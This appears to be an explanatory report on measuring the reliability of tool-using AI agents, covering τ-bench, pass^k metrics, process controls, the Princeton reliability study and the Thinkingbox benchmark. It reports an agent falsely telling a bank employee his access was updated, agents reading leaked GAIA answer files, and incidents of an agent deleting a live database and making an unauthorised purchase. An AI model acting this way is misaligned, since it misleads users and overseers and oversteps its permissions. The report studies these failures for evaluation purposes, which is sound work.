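# How reliable are tool-using AI agents in professional work, and what difference do workflows and checks make?

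## What tool-using agents are and how their reliability is measured

A tool-using AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions such as searching a company's records, editing a file, sending a message or making a payment. The model processes the current situation and requests an action, the software returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. Companies now use such agents to handle insurance claims, run shops, assist clinicians and change live software.

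How well this goes depends on both the agent's capability and its reliability. Capability is what an agent can do at least some of the time, and developers usually report it as an average success rate. Reliability is how consistently, robustly, predictably and safely the agent does what it can do. An agent that gets eight refunds in ten right is capable of refunds, but in a shop that handles a thousand a week, it would get about two hundred wrong. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that an average success rate also can't distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate, and they propose twelve metrics to fill that gap. The difference matters because a shop can send the difficult cases to its staff only if it knows which ones the agent is likely to get wrong.

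### One refund from start to finish

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents by having them serve simulated customers of an online shop. In one task, a customer named Mei Davis has received an order that includes a water bottle priced at 54.04, a pet bed and an office chair. She wants to return the bottle and exchange the other two items for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so she can't do both. She wants whichever option saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts.

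Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the machinery for OpenAI's coding agent, and other agents work in much the same way. The scaffold (the software around the model) assembles a prompt from the instructions, the list of tools and the user's message. The model answers with either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request that outside software runs. The scaffold runs the call, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The turn ends when the model writes to the user instead of calling another tool. For Davis's request the loop goes roughly like this:

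1. The agent looks up the order. It finds out who the customer is and calls a tool that returns the order record. Here it can pick the wrong order, or the wrong item, since each colour and size of a product has its own number.
2. It reads the policy. It can miss the rule that allows only one change, or apply a rule meant for orders that have not yet shipped.
3. It asks for confirmation. It tells Davis that she must choose, gives both savings (54.04 and 41.64) and waits for her answer. It can also skip this and act on a guess.
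4. It issues the refund by calling the return function with an order number, an item number and a payment method. One wrong value refunds the wrong thing. An extra call changes something nobody asked about.
5. It reports back. The message can be polite, clear and false, because nothing in the database has changed.

Most of these failures leave no trace in the conversation. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) lists the same kinds for business work generally: the right call on the wrong record, an update made before a required confirmation, an acceptable message when the records haven't changed, and a side effect that breaks policy. Good tests therefore check the backend state, meaning the records as they stand when the agent has finished. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a flight-booking agent says it has booked a flight, and the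 test is whether the reservation exists in the database.

Yao and colleagues grade the Davis task by comparing the final database with the one correct outcome and checking that the agent mentioned both sums. They acknowledge that an agent that issues the return without asking first breaks the policy but can still get full marks, because the database looks the same either way. Anthropic's sample test for a refund partly addresses this by also checking the tool calls. The agent must verify the customer's identity, keep the refund to 100 or less and send a confirmation.

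### Tools, retrieval, memory and scaffold

The model receives each tool as a name, a description and a list of the values the tool needs. *Open, Reliable, and Collective* (Dang, Dao and Jiang, 2026) distinguishes two ways tool use can fail. The agent can choose the wrong tool or give it the wrong values, or the tool itself can be incorrect, out of date or unavailable. A better model mostly helps with the first kind of failure.

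Retrieval is a search whose results go into the prompt. It lets an agent work from a company's current refund policy instead of what the model learned in training. If the search returns last year's policy, the agent may give a wrong answer even though it follows that policy carefully.

A model's context window is the amount of text it can use at one time. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, reserves the term long-term memory for information that stays available across steps or sessions. A system with a huge context window may still start every session with no information from earlier ones. When a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter stand-in, a step called compaction. The survey describes research in which compaction silently erased safety constraints given at the start of a task, since a summary that keeps what the task needs can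 easily omit a rule that has not come up since.

The scaffold, which connects all of these parts, can matter as much as the choice of model. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran the open-weight model Devstral-2 on 500 software-repair tasks in two scaffolds. It solved 63.5% of them in one and 34.9% in the other. A benchmark score therefore measures the model and scaffold together, and a company that buys only the model can't assume it will get the same results. Chen and colleagues report that, past some point, adding more scaffolding makes results worse.

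### How errors accumulate

Suppose every step of a task succeeds with probability p, and a single failed step ruins the whole. The chance of finishing t steps is then p^t. With 99% success per step:

- 10 steps succeed together about 90% of the time (0.99^10 = 0.904)
- 50 steps, about 61% (0.99^50 = 0.605)
- 100 steps, about 37% (0.99^100 = 0.366)

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the same formula to estimate the longest task an agent can finish with success rate s. The answer is roughly ln(s) / ln(p) steps, where p is the success rate per step. At 99% per step, an agent has even odds of finishing 69 steps; at 99.9%, 693. They are optimistic because a gain too small to notice on short tasks multiplies the length of task an agent can finish. But to finish a 50-step task 99% of the time, an agent can make no more than about one error in 5,000 steps.

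The calculation assumes that each step has the same chance of success whatever happened before, and that the agent never repairs a mistake. Sinha and colleagues state these assumptions, but real agents violate both.

Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, named a word at every turn and asked for the running total. Qwen3-32B, the best of the models they tested without step-by-step reasoning, was nearly perfect on the first step, but its chance of having made no mistake fell below half within 15 turns. Accuracy on individual turns also fell, so the decline was steeper than a constant error rate would produce. The researchers then planted wrong totals in the conversation history and found that models made more errors when the history contained more of them. Models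 that reason before answering were largely unaffected. The strongest of these in 2025, GPT-5, could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

An agent can recover from a mistake only if it notices it. In *τ-bench*, a refund to a payment method that is not in the customer's profile returns an error, and the agent can look up the right one and try again. But a refund for the wrong item returns no error if the request is otherwise valid. Workflows are useful partly because a check after a step can reveal mistakes like this.

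Repeating a task does little to correct mistakes that a model makes consistently. *LEAD* (2026), a study of long reasoning tasks, found that a model that is consistently wrong on even one step has practically no chance of getting the whole task right, even if several attempts vote on the answer. Voting doesn't remove the mistake because the attempts share it.

Researchers still disagree about how the risk of failure changes over a long task. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) found that a constant risk per minute fitted data from METR well. METR is a research organisation that measures how long a task agents can complete, based on the time a human would need. On that model, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, and the tasks an agent completes 99% of the time are about one seventieth as long as those it completes half the time. Ord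 withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026 and, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton in which the risk falls as the task proceeds, for every model examined.

That reading may not hold either. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the same curve can arise when every task has a constant risk but some tasks are harder than others, because the easier ones keep the success rate up at long durations. Zhao also ran four preregistered experiments on two open models, comparing accuracy on the same opening steps in a shorter task and in one twice as long. Accuracy was lower in the longer task every time. The task was synthetic and very different from office work, but the result weakens the idea that a long job is equivalent to a series of short ones.

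Chen and colleagues call independent compounding a useful null model, and that seems right. It explains why agents fail more often on longer tasks, but it can't be used to determine how long a task a company can safely hand over. Ord notes that two curves that fit METR's data about equally well differ by a factor of twenty on the length of task an agent would complete 99% of the time.

### pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

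The direct way to test an agent's consistency is to give it the same task several times, resetting everything in between. Bjarnason and colleagues did this ten times for each of 500 software tasks, using three models in two scaffolds at two settings each, for 60,000 runs in all. The overall score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they looked at. Setting the temperature (the control for randomness in a model's choice of words) to zero did not remove the variation, because the computing systems that run the models also introduce small differences. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of the text and then followed different strategies. Computing resources also affect scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a 6-point gap on one coding benchmark between the best- and worst-resourced setups. A lead of two or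 three points from a single run may therefore not show that one agent is better than another.

Three measures summarise repeated runs. If the agent's chance of success on a given task is p, then:

- pass@1 is the average of p over all tasks, the ordinary success rate
- pass@k is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k, the share of tasks solved in at least one of k runs
- pass^k is the average of p^k, the share of tasks solved in all k runs

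Each task's success rate is raised to the power before the results are averaged, and this order matters. For example, two agents might both succeed 80% of the time, but Agent A always solves the same eight tasks in ten and never the other two, while Agent B has an 80% chance of solving each task.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 80% | 80% |
| pass@8 | 80% | over 99.9% |
| pass^8 | 80% | about 17% |

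The two agents get the same score on the usual measure, but they should be managed in opposite ways. Agent A's employer should find out which tasks it cannot do and give those to someone else, because retrying them wastes money. With Agent B, retrying nearly always works eventually, provided a person or an automated check can recognise the good result. Without such a check, any piece of B's work could be wrong.

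Real agents fall between the two. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) shows that pass^k cannot be lower than the overall success rate raised to the power k, and that a gap between them means the runs share hidden conditions, such as the difficulty of the task. Bjarnason and colleagues measured a pass@1 of 34.4% for the coding model DeepSWE-preview, with a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, pass@5 would have been about 88% and pass^5 about 0.5%. So this agent solves some tasks nearly every time, hardly ever solves a larger group, and succeeds or fails by chance on the rest. Stronger models still show the gap. On the business requests of Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 succeeds in 66.5% of single runs and solves 47.5% of tasks in all twenty runs.

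Nobody observes p itself, so testers estimate it from n runs with c successes. Yao and colleagues, who introduced pass^k, use these formulas for each task and then average over tasks, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a:

- pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
- pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

The estimates are correct on average but can be far off for a single task. *AgentWorld* (2026), which describes a system for testing agents, calculates a pass^8 of 2.2% for an agent that succeeded in 8 of 10 runs and interprets this as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. If the agent's true success rate is 80%, that chance is about 17%. With ten runs of one task, the formula can only give 0%, 2.2%, 20% or 100%, so a reliable estimate of pass^8 requires many tasks or many more than eight runs per task.

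### Process controls, and work that takes effect at once

All these numbers describe an agent inside one particular setup. What reaches the customer also depends on process controls, meaning anything outside the model that shapes or checks its work. For the refund agent they could look like this:

- Procedure: the agent must verify the customer's identity before it opens an order.
- Permission limit: its account cannot pay out more than 100, whatever the model decides.
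- Approval gate: any refund above 50 waits until a supervisor agrees.
- Automatic checker: software rejects a refund for an item that is not in the order.
- Monitoring: a manager gets an alert when the day's refunds reach twice the usual number.
- Escalation: the agent passes the case to a person when the customer disputes the policy.

A rule in the agent's instructions is weaker than a rule in the software. *τ-bench* contains both. The booking system rejects an unknown payment method, but the agent has to work out how many bags an airline passenger must pay for, and nothing stops it from entering the wrong number. A software rule may also cover only some of the agent's tools. Bolin notes that the sandbox in Codex, which restricts access to files and the network, applies only to the tool for running commands on the computer. Tools that a user connects from elsewhere have to enforce their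 own limits.

Deployments differ most in whether a person sees the work before it takes effect. A programmer who reads an agent's proposed change and rejects it loses a few minutes. If the agent makes the same change directly in a live system, the mistake is already doing damage by the time someone finds it. The choice of reliability measure therefore depends on how the work is checked. Pass@k is informative when a reviewer or a good test can pick out an attempt that works, and in that case an erratic agent may still be useful. When each action reaches a customer immediately, pass^k is closer to what the business will experience.

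Review also has limits. Chen and colleagues observe that an agent can't run unattended for long if someone has to approve every action first, so organisations have to decide which actions need approval. Singapore's government published guidance on this in January 2026. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, the announcement from its digital ministry (MDDI), recommends limiting agents' autonomy and their access to tools and data, and defining checkpoints for human approval. IMDA, the agency behind the framework, suggests placing checkpoints before high-stakes and irreversible actions. It also warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. For example, a supervisor who has approved two hundred correct refunds may not read the next one very closely. IMDA wants organisations to audit the human oversight itself regularly.

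Most agent use still seems to involve some safeguards. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how customers use its models, found that 80% of agents' actions came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of actions, though they may have looked only after the action was taken. Just 0.8% of actions were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but that is still about 8,000 in every million.

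## The Princeton study: fifteen models on twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tried to measure agents' reliability separately from their accuracy, meaning their average success rate. They tested fifteen models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, and presented the results at ICML, a machine-learning conference. They conclude that the models became much more accurate over those two years but only slightly more reliable. What that means for a company depends on how the researchers define reliability.

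### Four dimensions from safety engineering

Engineers who build aircraft, reactors and cars have to show how often a system works and how it behaves when things go wrong. Rabanser and colleagues compared the standards in these and similar industries and found that four concerns recur under different names.

Consistency means that a system does the same thing each time under the same conditions. A reactor's protection system, for instance, must respond the same way every time a shutdown is needed. Robustness means that a system keeps working when conditions get worse, which is why carmakers test how a vehicle responds to a failed sensor or bad weather. Predictability means that people can tell when a system is likely to fail. The US nuclear regulator models thousands of ways in which a reactor could go wrong, and many industrial systems switch to a limited "safe mode" when uncertainty gets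 too high. Safety means that failures do limited damage. In aviation the target is no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. The researchers' definition of safety doesn't cover deliberate attacks or whether an AI system has good values.

Engineers also have an older, stricter definition of reliability, which is the probability that a system works without failure for a given period under given conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that nobody can yet calculate this for agents. An agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route, so people disagree about what counts as a failure. Nobody can list in advance everything a customer might ask, and the software and data around the agent keep changing. The researchers therefore offer their measures as a practical starting point, not a new definition.

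### The twelve measures

Every measure runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Action mix | Whether runs use the same kinds of action |
| | Action order | Whether runs take those actions in the same order |
| | Resources | How steady cost, time and number of calls are |
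| Robustness | Faults | How much accuracy remains when tools fail |
| | Environment | How much remains when data and tool formats change |
| | Prompts | How much remains when someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate |
| | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures |
| | Brier score | Calibration and discrimination together |
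| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks without a rule violation |
| | Harm severity | How mild the violations are when they happen |

Outcome consistency for one task is (2p − 1)^2, where p is the share of runs that succeeded. Four successes in five runs give (2 × 0.8 − 1)^2 = 0.36, as does one success in five, while three in five give 0.04. Five successes and five failures both score 1, because the measure does not depend on whether the agent was right. An agent's score is the average over all tasks.

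The researchers corrected this formula after publishing a preprint, and Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's public dashboard, credits four readers with noticing the mistake. The old formula gave zero to every task with mixed results, so an agent that succeeded four times in five scored the same as one that succeeded three times in five. Older figures are therefore not comparable with current ones. They include the range of 30% to 75% for outcome consistency that Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan gave in *New Paper*, an essay about the preprint. Princeton's *Methodology* still prints the old formula.

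Suppose an agent looks up a booking, checks the policy and cancels the flight. In a second run, it takes the same actions but checks the policy before looking up the booking. The score for action mix is 1 because the actions are the same. The score for action order is 0.33 because two of the three positions differ. The change in order would matter to an auditor who has to follow what the agent did, even if both customers got the right result.

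The formulas for the other dimensions are:

- Fault robustness = accuracy with faults / accuracy without faults, capped at 1. An agent that drops from 80% to 72% scores 0.9. The measures for environment and prompts use the same ratio.
- Calibration = 1 − the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, after sorting tasks into groups by confidence and weighting each group by its size. If an agent always says 90% and is right 55% of the time, it scores 0.65.
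- Discrimination = the share of all pairs of one success and one failure in which the success had the higher confidence. Ties count half. An agent that gives every task the same confidence scores 0.5, which is no better than chance.
- Brier score = 1 − the average of (c − y)^2, where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.
- Safety = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm severity score). This subtracts the frequency of violations multiplied by their average weight, which is 0.25 for a low-severity violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a high one.

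For example, Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists a compliance of 0.936 and a harm severity score of 0.4. This means the agent broke a rule in 6.4% of cases, and these violations had an average severity weight of 0.6. Its safety score is therefore 1 − 0.064 × 0.6 = 0.962.

The overall reliability score is the unweighted average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured by the Brier score. The researchers report safety separately because an average would hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still get a good average.

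### How the researchers ran the tests

The study used two very different benchmarks. GAIA consists of questions that are hard for AI systems, though people get more than 90% of them right. Each question has one short correct answer, but to find it an agent may have to browse the web, run code or read an attached spreadsheet. The study used 165 questions at three levels of difficulty. The other benchmark was the airline part of *τ-bench*, in which the agent serves simulated passengers who want to book, change or cancel flights. Of its 50 tasks, the study used the 26 that earlier researchers had verified.

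Rabanser and colleagues planned five runs of every task. They set the temperature to zero where the model allowed it, so that the remaining variation would come from the computing systems. They then repeated the tasks with four changes:

- Rewording. GPT-4o wrote five versions of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments but all the original information. A formal question about the population of a capital city ended up closing with "latest census pls".
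- Faults. Each tool call had a 20% chance of a fault. Timeouts were the most common kind, followed by server errors and refusals because of too many requests.
- Altered formats. A departure time of 14:00 became 2:00 PM, for instance, and fields in the airline's database got slightly different names.
- Confidence. After each task the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers chose this method because a company that rents a commercial model usually can't inspect its internal workings.

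To measure safety, the study used GPT-4o to check the records of the runs for violations. In the airline tasks, these included wrong amounts, skipped identity checks, cancellations the customer had not requested, and exceptions made because a customer pleaded or threatened to complain.

### Small overall gains, and where they came from

The preprint covered models released up to January 2026. Princeton's tracker now also includes GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, but not yet Claude Opus 4.8. These are its scores for five of the fifteen models, averaged over both benchmarks:

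| Model and release | Accuracy | Overall reliability | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku, March 2024 | 16.7% | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 62.2% | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 46.7% | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 71.1% | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, May 2026 | 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.97 |

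No model scores above 0.87 for overall reliability. GPT-5.5 is more than four times as accurate as Claude 3 Haiku, but its average consistency is the same. Almost all of its gain in overall reliability comes from predictability. Robustness could add little, because the oldest model already scored 0.92 on it.

Progress also differed between the benchmarks, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and hardly any on GAIA. The researchers suggest that a fixed set of tools and rules makes it easier for agents to behave consistently. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists a reliability of 0.89 on the airline tasks and 0.79 on GAIA. According to the tracker, GPT-5.5 is no more reliable on GAIA than its predecessor. The predecessor is presumably a version of GPT-5.2 with more reasoning, since Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA lists plain GPT-5.2 at only 0.72.

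### Consistency

The airline scores appear to be based on three runs per task, not five, because GPT-5.5's accuracy of 79.5% equals 62 successes in 78 runs (three for each of the 26 tasks), and no number of successes in 130 runs (five for each task) rounds to that figure. With three runs, a task with mixed results scores 0.11 for outcome consistency, so GPT-5.5's score of 0.829 means its results varied on five tasks. The same calculation gives six tasks for GPT-5.2 (Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*) and seven for the oldest model, Claude 3 Haiku (Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*). Differences of one or two tasks are too small to rank these models.

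They also hide a large practical improvement. Those same figures imply that GPT-5.5 solved 18 or 19 of the 26 tasks in all three runs, while Claude 3 Haiku solved at most three, so an airline choosing between them would see a much higher pass^3 with GPT-5.5. Claude 3 Haiku gets a good consistency score mainly because it repeatedly fails the same tasks. The finding that consistency has barely improved is correct on the researchers' definition, but customers could still get the right result more dependably than in 2024.

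The number of runs also affects the score. An agent whose results were coin flips would average 0.20 over five runs and 0.33 over three, because fewer runs are more likely to agree by chance. A company comparing agents on this measure should use the same number of runs for each.

Across repeated runs, agents were more consistent in the kinds of action they took than in the order they took them. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 scored 0.71 for action mix and 0.53 for action order. Costs also varied more on GAIA, particularly on the hardest questions, where Gemini and many Claude models took many more actions. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues think this is because a more capable model has more ways to approach a task. That variety may be harmless when every approach leads to the right answer, and they suggest leaving the action measures out of the average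 where variety is welcome.

### Faults and reworded requests

Tool failures seemed to have little effect on most agents' accuracy. Twelve of the fifteen scored at least 0.95 for fault robustness on Princeton's tracker, averaged over both benchmarks. GPT-5.2 was a clear exception, keeping only 62% of its accuracy on GAIA when tools failed.

The test may have been too easy, however. In the published pseudocode, the test software retries a failed call up to three times before it passes an error to the agent. The retries have a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of working, so all three fail only about one time in ten (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.105). If the software ran as written, an error reached the agent on about 2% of calls, although the headline fault rate was 20%. An agent making ten calls would see no errors in about four runs out of five. The high scores are therefore weak evidence that agents can handle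 a real outage, which might last for hours and affect every call.

Rewording the prompts caused more trouble. On GAIA the scores range from 0.66 to 1.00. Princeton's *Provider* page for Google lists Gemini 2.5 Flash at 0.97 for faults on that benchmark but 0.69 for reworded prompts, so its accuracy fell from 46.7% to about 32% when the questions looked as if they had been typed in a hurry. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a year newer, scores 0.88. On the airline tasks, most of the leading models lost little. Rabanser and colleagues attribute the difference to how much freedom each benchmark allows. An airline agent has only a few valid actions, so a slight misreading often does no harm, but a slight misreading of a research question can lead to an entirely different search.

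This matters for anyone who tests an agent on tidy requests written by their own staff, since customers won't write that way. It also suggests using a form with fixed fields for the order number and the desired change, which would leave less for the agent to misread, though the study did not test one.

### Confidence

An agent that could identify the tasks it was likely to fail could pass them to a person. Newer models are better at estimating their overall success rate, but they have not consistently improved at identifying which tasks they will fail.

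Calibration can improve while discrimination gets worse. On GAIA, calibration rose from 0.63 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.79 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, while discrimination fell from 0.77 to 0.57. The newer model's confidence matches its accuracy more closely on average but is a much worse guide to whether any single answer is correct. By contrast, discrimination on the airline tasks rose from 0.57 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to 0.72 for GPT-5.5.

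Part of the improvement in calibration comes from improved accuracy. An agent that always claims to be 100% certain gets calibration and Brier scores equal to its accuracy. Gemini 3.5 Flash comes very close to this on the airline tasks, with an accuracy of 80.8%, a calibration of 0.81, a Brier score of 0.82 and a discrimination of 0.52. Its predictability looks good because it is usually right, and its confidence ratings add almost no information. GPT-5.5 is slightly less accurate on those tasks but has a calibration of 0.89, so its ratings contain some information. Because the Brier score makes up a third of the overall reliability score, the overall score is less independent of accuracy than the researchers intended.

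Discrimination is the measure for a company to check before setting up escalation. Rabanser and colleagues calculated how accurate each agent would be if it handled only the tasks it felt most confident about. On the airline tasks, this hardly improved accuracy for most models. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did somewhat better than they would have on randomly chosen tasks. With most models, a rule such as "ask a supervisor when confidence is below 80%" would have sent staff a nearly random selection of cases.

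### Rule violations

Safety improved most clearly. On the airline tasks, Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule in about 64% of runs and GPT-5.5 in about 6%. Most of the remaining violations were low or moderate in severity. The most common violation across all models was a wrong charge or refund.

This result is useful for designing workflows because payments are among the easier things for ordinary software to check, for example by comparing a refund with what the customer paid. It is harder for software to detect that an agent has bent a rule because a passenger told a sad story.

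These scores are based on few violations, and GPT-5.5's figure for harm severity comes from about five runs. GPT-4o did all the judging, and the researchers had not validated its verdicts against human ones. A review of the preprint on PREreview makes the general point that a judge of this kind needs to be reliable itself, and nobody has established that. The fall from 64% to 6% is probably too large for judging errors to explain, but such errors could easily affect comparisons between recent models.

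### Flawed answer keys

The researchers left out 24 of the 50 airline tasks because Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in them in 2025. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the airline tasks, some answer keys had the wrong passenger details, and others required the agent to break the airline's policy, for example by cancelling a flight it was not allowed to cancel. Some requests were ambiguous, and some asked for flights on past dates.

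Such errors lower an agent's calibration score as well as its accuracy score. Suppose a passenger asks for a cancellation that the policy forbids, and the agent correctly refuses. A faulty key marks the refusal as a failure and would give full marks to an agent that broke the rule. If the agent that refused then says it is 95% confident, the benchmark also records it as badly overconfident, even though its confidence was justified.

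Princeton published scores for one model, GPT-5.2 at a very high reasoning setting, with and without the faulty tasks:

| | All 50 tasks | The 26 verified tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 51.6% | 67.7% |
| Calibration | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Discrimination | 0.62 | 0.75 |

The figures in Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, original)* and *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, clean)* imply an accuracy of only about 34% on the faulty tasks. Across all the models, predictability and safety improved in almost every case once the researchers removed those tasks. Consistency and robustness showed no clear pattern, and an agent can be consistent while failing an impossible task every time.

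GAIA had the opposite problem, because agents could find the answers. The researchers found that, in their scaffold, the file containing each question also contained its solution and was in a folder the agent could open. File names revealed which benchmark the agent was taking, and in many cases agents went straight to websites that host the answers. The scaffold also had faults that held agents back, such as a missing component that made every task with an Excel file fail. The researchers corrected all of this for the final version. A company that builds its own test should read some of the records, because neither kind of error is visible in the final score.

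### What the study leaves open

The study's two benchmarks cover little of what agents do at work, and its 26 airline tasks are a small sample, so each task accounts for nearly four percentage points. The study also used only one scaffold for each benchmark. PREreview's reviewer considers this an important gap, because companies mostly improve reliability by changing what surrounds the model: how often it retries, what it falls back on and when it asks a person. The study can't show how much such changes would help.

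Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero, except for reasoning models, where they had to keep the provider's default. They acknowledge that a zero setting may make agents look more consistent than they would be in use, because some agents work better at a higher temperature.

The choice of weights is harder to defend or attack because it depends on the job. The reviewer notes that a bank would care far more about harmful errors than about fluctuating costs, and that the twelve measures may overlap and count the same strength twice. The researchers reply that users can change the weights or drop a measure. For example, consistency matters less for a brainstorming tool, which would be useless if it produced the same ideas every time. The researchers also chose the measures before running the experiments, so they did not pick the ones that best supported their conclusion. Still, the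 table above shows that the weights can greatly affect the overall result. GPT-5.5, released two years after Claude 3 Haiku, scored no better on consistency but nearly twice as high on predictability.

The researchers also argue that measurements like theirs could have warned of known failures, including the deletion of a live database by Replit's coding agent. This is plausible for some of the failures. For instance, testing whether an agent obeys a rule to ask before buying might have warned of the unauthorised purchase by OpenAI's Operator. But the researchers matched measures to failures after the failures had happened, and nobody has shown that the scores predict incidents.

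### Would enough capability make reliability redundant?

A sceptic could argue that reliability needs no separate attention because agents will become reliable if models keep improving. An agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent, and it can truthfully claim complete confidence every time.

Rabanser and colleagues accept that this is true of a perfect agent but consider it irrelevant to any real one. They argue that if an agent is imperfect, it still matters whether it fails on the same tasks in every run or on different ones. They also expect developers to keep creating harder benchmarks, so that models remain well short of perfect on the tasks people want them to do.

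Under the formula for outcome consistency, higher accuracy forces consistency up, but the effect is strong only when accuracy is close to 100%. An agent with average accuracy a can't have a consistency below (2a − 1)^2 over the same runs. At 80% accuracy, roughly the best in the study, that minimum is 0.36, so an agent could still behave very erratically. At 99% accuracy, the minimum is 0.96.

Even 99% accuracy may leave unacceptable failures. In their essay, Rabanser and colleagues estimate that an agent working alone in a high-stakes setting would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before the pattern of its failures stopped mattering. They doubt that agents based on language models are on course for that, but admit they could be wrong. If the trend in their preprint continued in a straight line, agents would reach perfect reliability in three years. They expect progress to slow because going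 from 99% to 99.9% should be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%, though they did not measure this.

The two benchmarks together have 191 tasks, too few to show that an agent fails less than once in a thousand tasks. To show that with 95% confidence, a tester would need about 3,000 independent tasks without a failure.

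## Thinkingbox: twenty attempts at each of 507 business requests

Thinkingbox is a benchmark of 507 business requests, such as refunds, hotel changes and insurance claims. In 2026 Li and colleagues, from Microsoft and four American universities, gave eighteen models twenty attempts at every request, or 10,140 runs per model. The Princeton study planned five ordinary runs per task, which is too few to separate the tasks an agent always gets right from those it usually gets right.

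### Requests, policies and hidden checks

The requests come from customers or staff of five fictional organisations: an online shop, a hotel-booking company, a car insurer, the internal IT desk of a digital bank, and the IT and HR desk of a consulting firm. The agent gets the organisation's written policy (about 950 to 3,700 words) and 27 to 38 tools for looking up and changing records. Tasks take four to nine actions on average, depending on the organisation.

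Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, plays the person making the request. The opening message is fixed and often leaves out something the agent needs. The simulated user has a private list of the missing facts and instructions to reveal them only when the agent asks. For example, a shopper who wants to upgrade her membership doesn't give her email address until the agent asks for it.

As in τ-bench, software compares the final databases with the one correct end state for the task. The agent can reach that state by any route, but a missing change, a wrong value or an extra change makes the run a failure. In an example from Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job*, a traveller asks for a quiet room, and the agent fails if it confirms the request but leaves the booking's special-requests field empty.

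In 30 of the tasks, GPT-5.4-mini also grades the agent's final message, for example by checking whether the agent warned the customer that a quiet room isn't guaranteed. In the other 477, what the agent tells the customer doesn't affect the score.

### One failed run

Daniel Wright, an employee of the fictional bank, wants more access to an internal application called Admin Panel. The agent searches the policy, then asks for his email address, his current access and his reason. Wright replies that he has read-only access but has just been promoted to Lead. The agent finds him in the staff records and confirms his role and read-only access, having made no mistakes so far.

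It then calls the tool that grants access, which returns an error because Wright already has access to Admin Panel. To finish the job, the agent needs to revoke the read-only access, grant the higher level, check that this worked and record the change in a support ticket. Instead it tells Wright that it has updated his access, and ends the conversation. The databases contain neither the new access nor the ticket.

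Wright will discover this the next time he tries to change a record. A manager who read only the conversation would see a courteous agent that asked sensible questions and solved the problem.

### Results

These are the results for six of the eighteen models:

| Model | Successful runs (pass@1) | Requests solved at least once | Requests solved all 20 times | Requests never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
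| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 241 (47.5%) | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 128 (25.2%) | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 231 (45.6%) | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 68 (13.4%) | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.3% | 38 (7.5%) | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32.1% | 56.2% | 70 (13.8%) | 222 |

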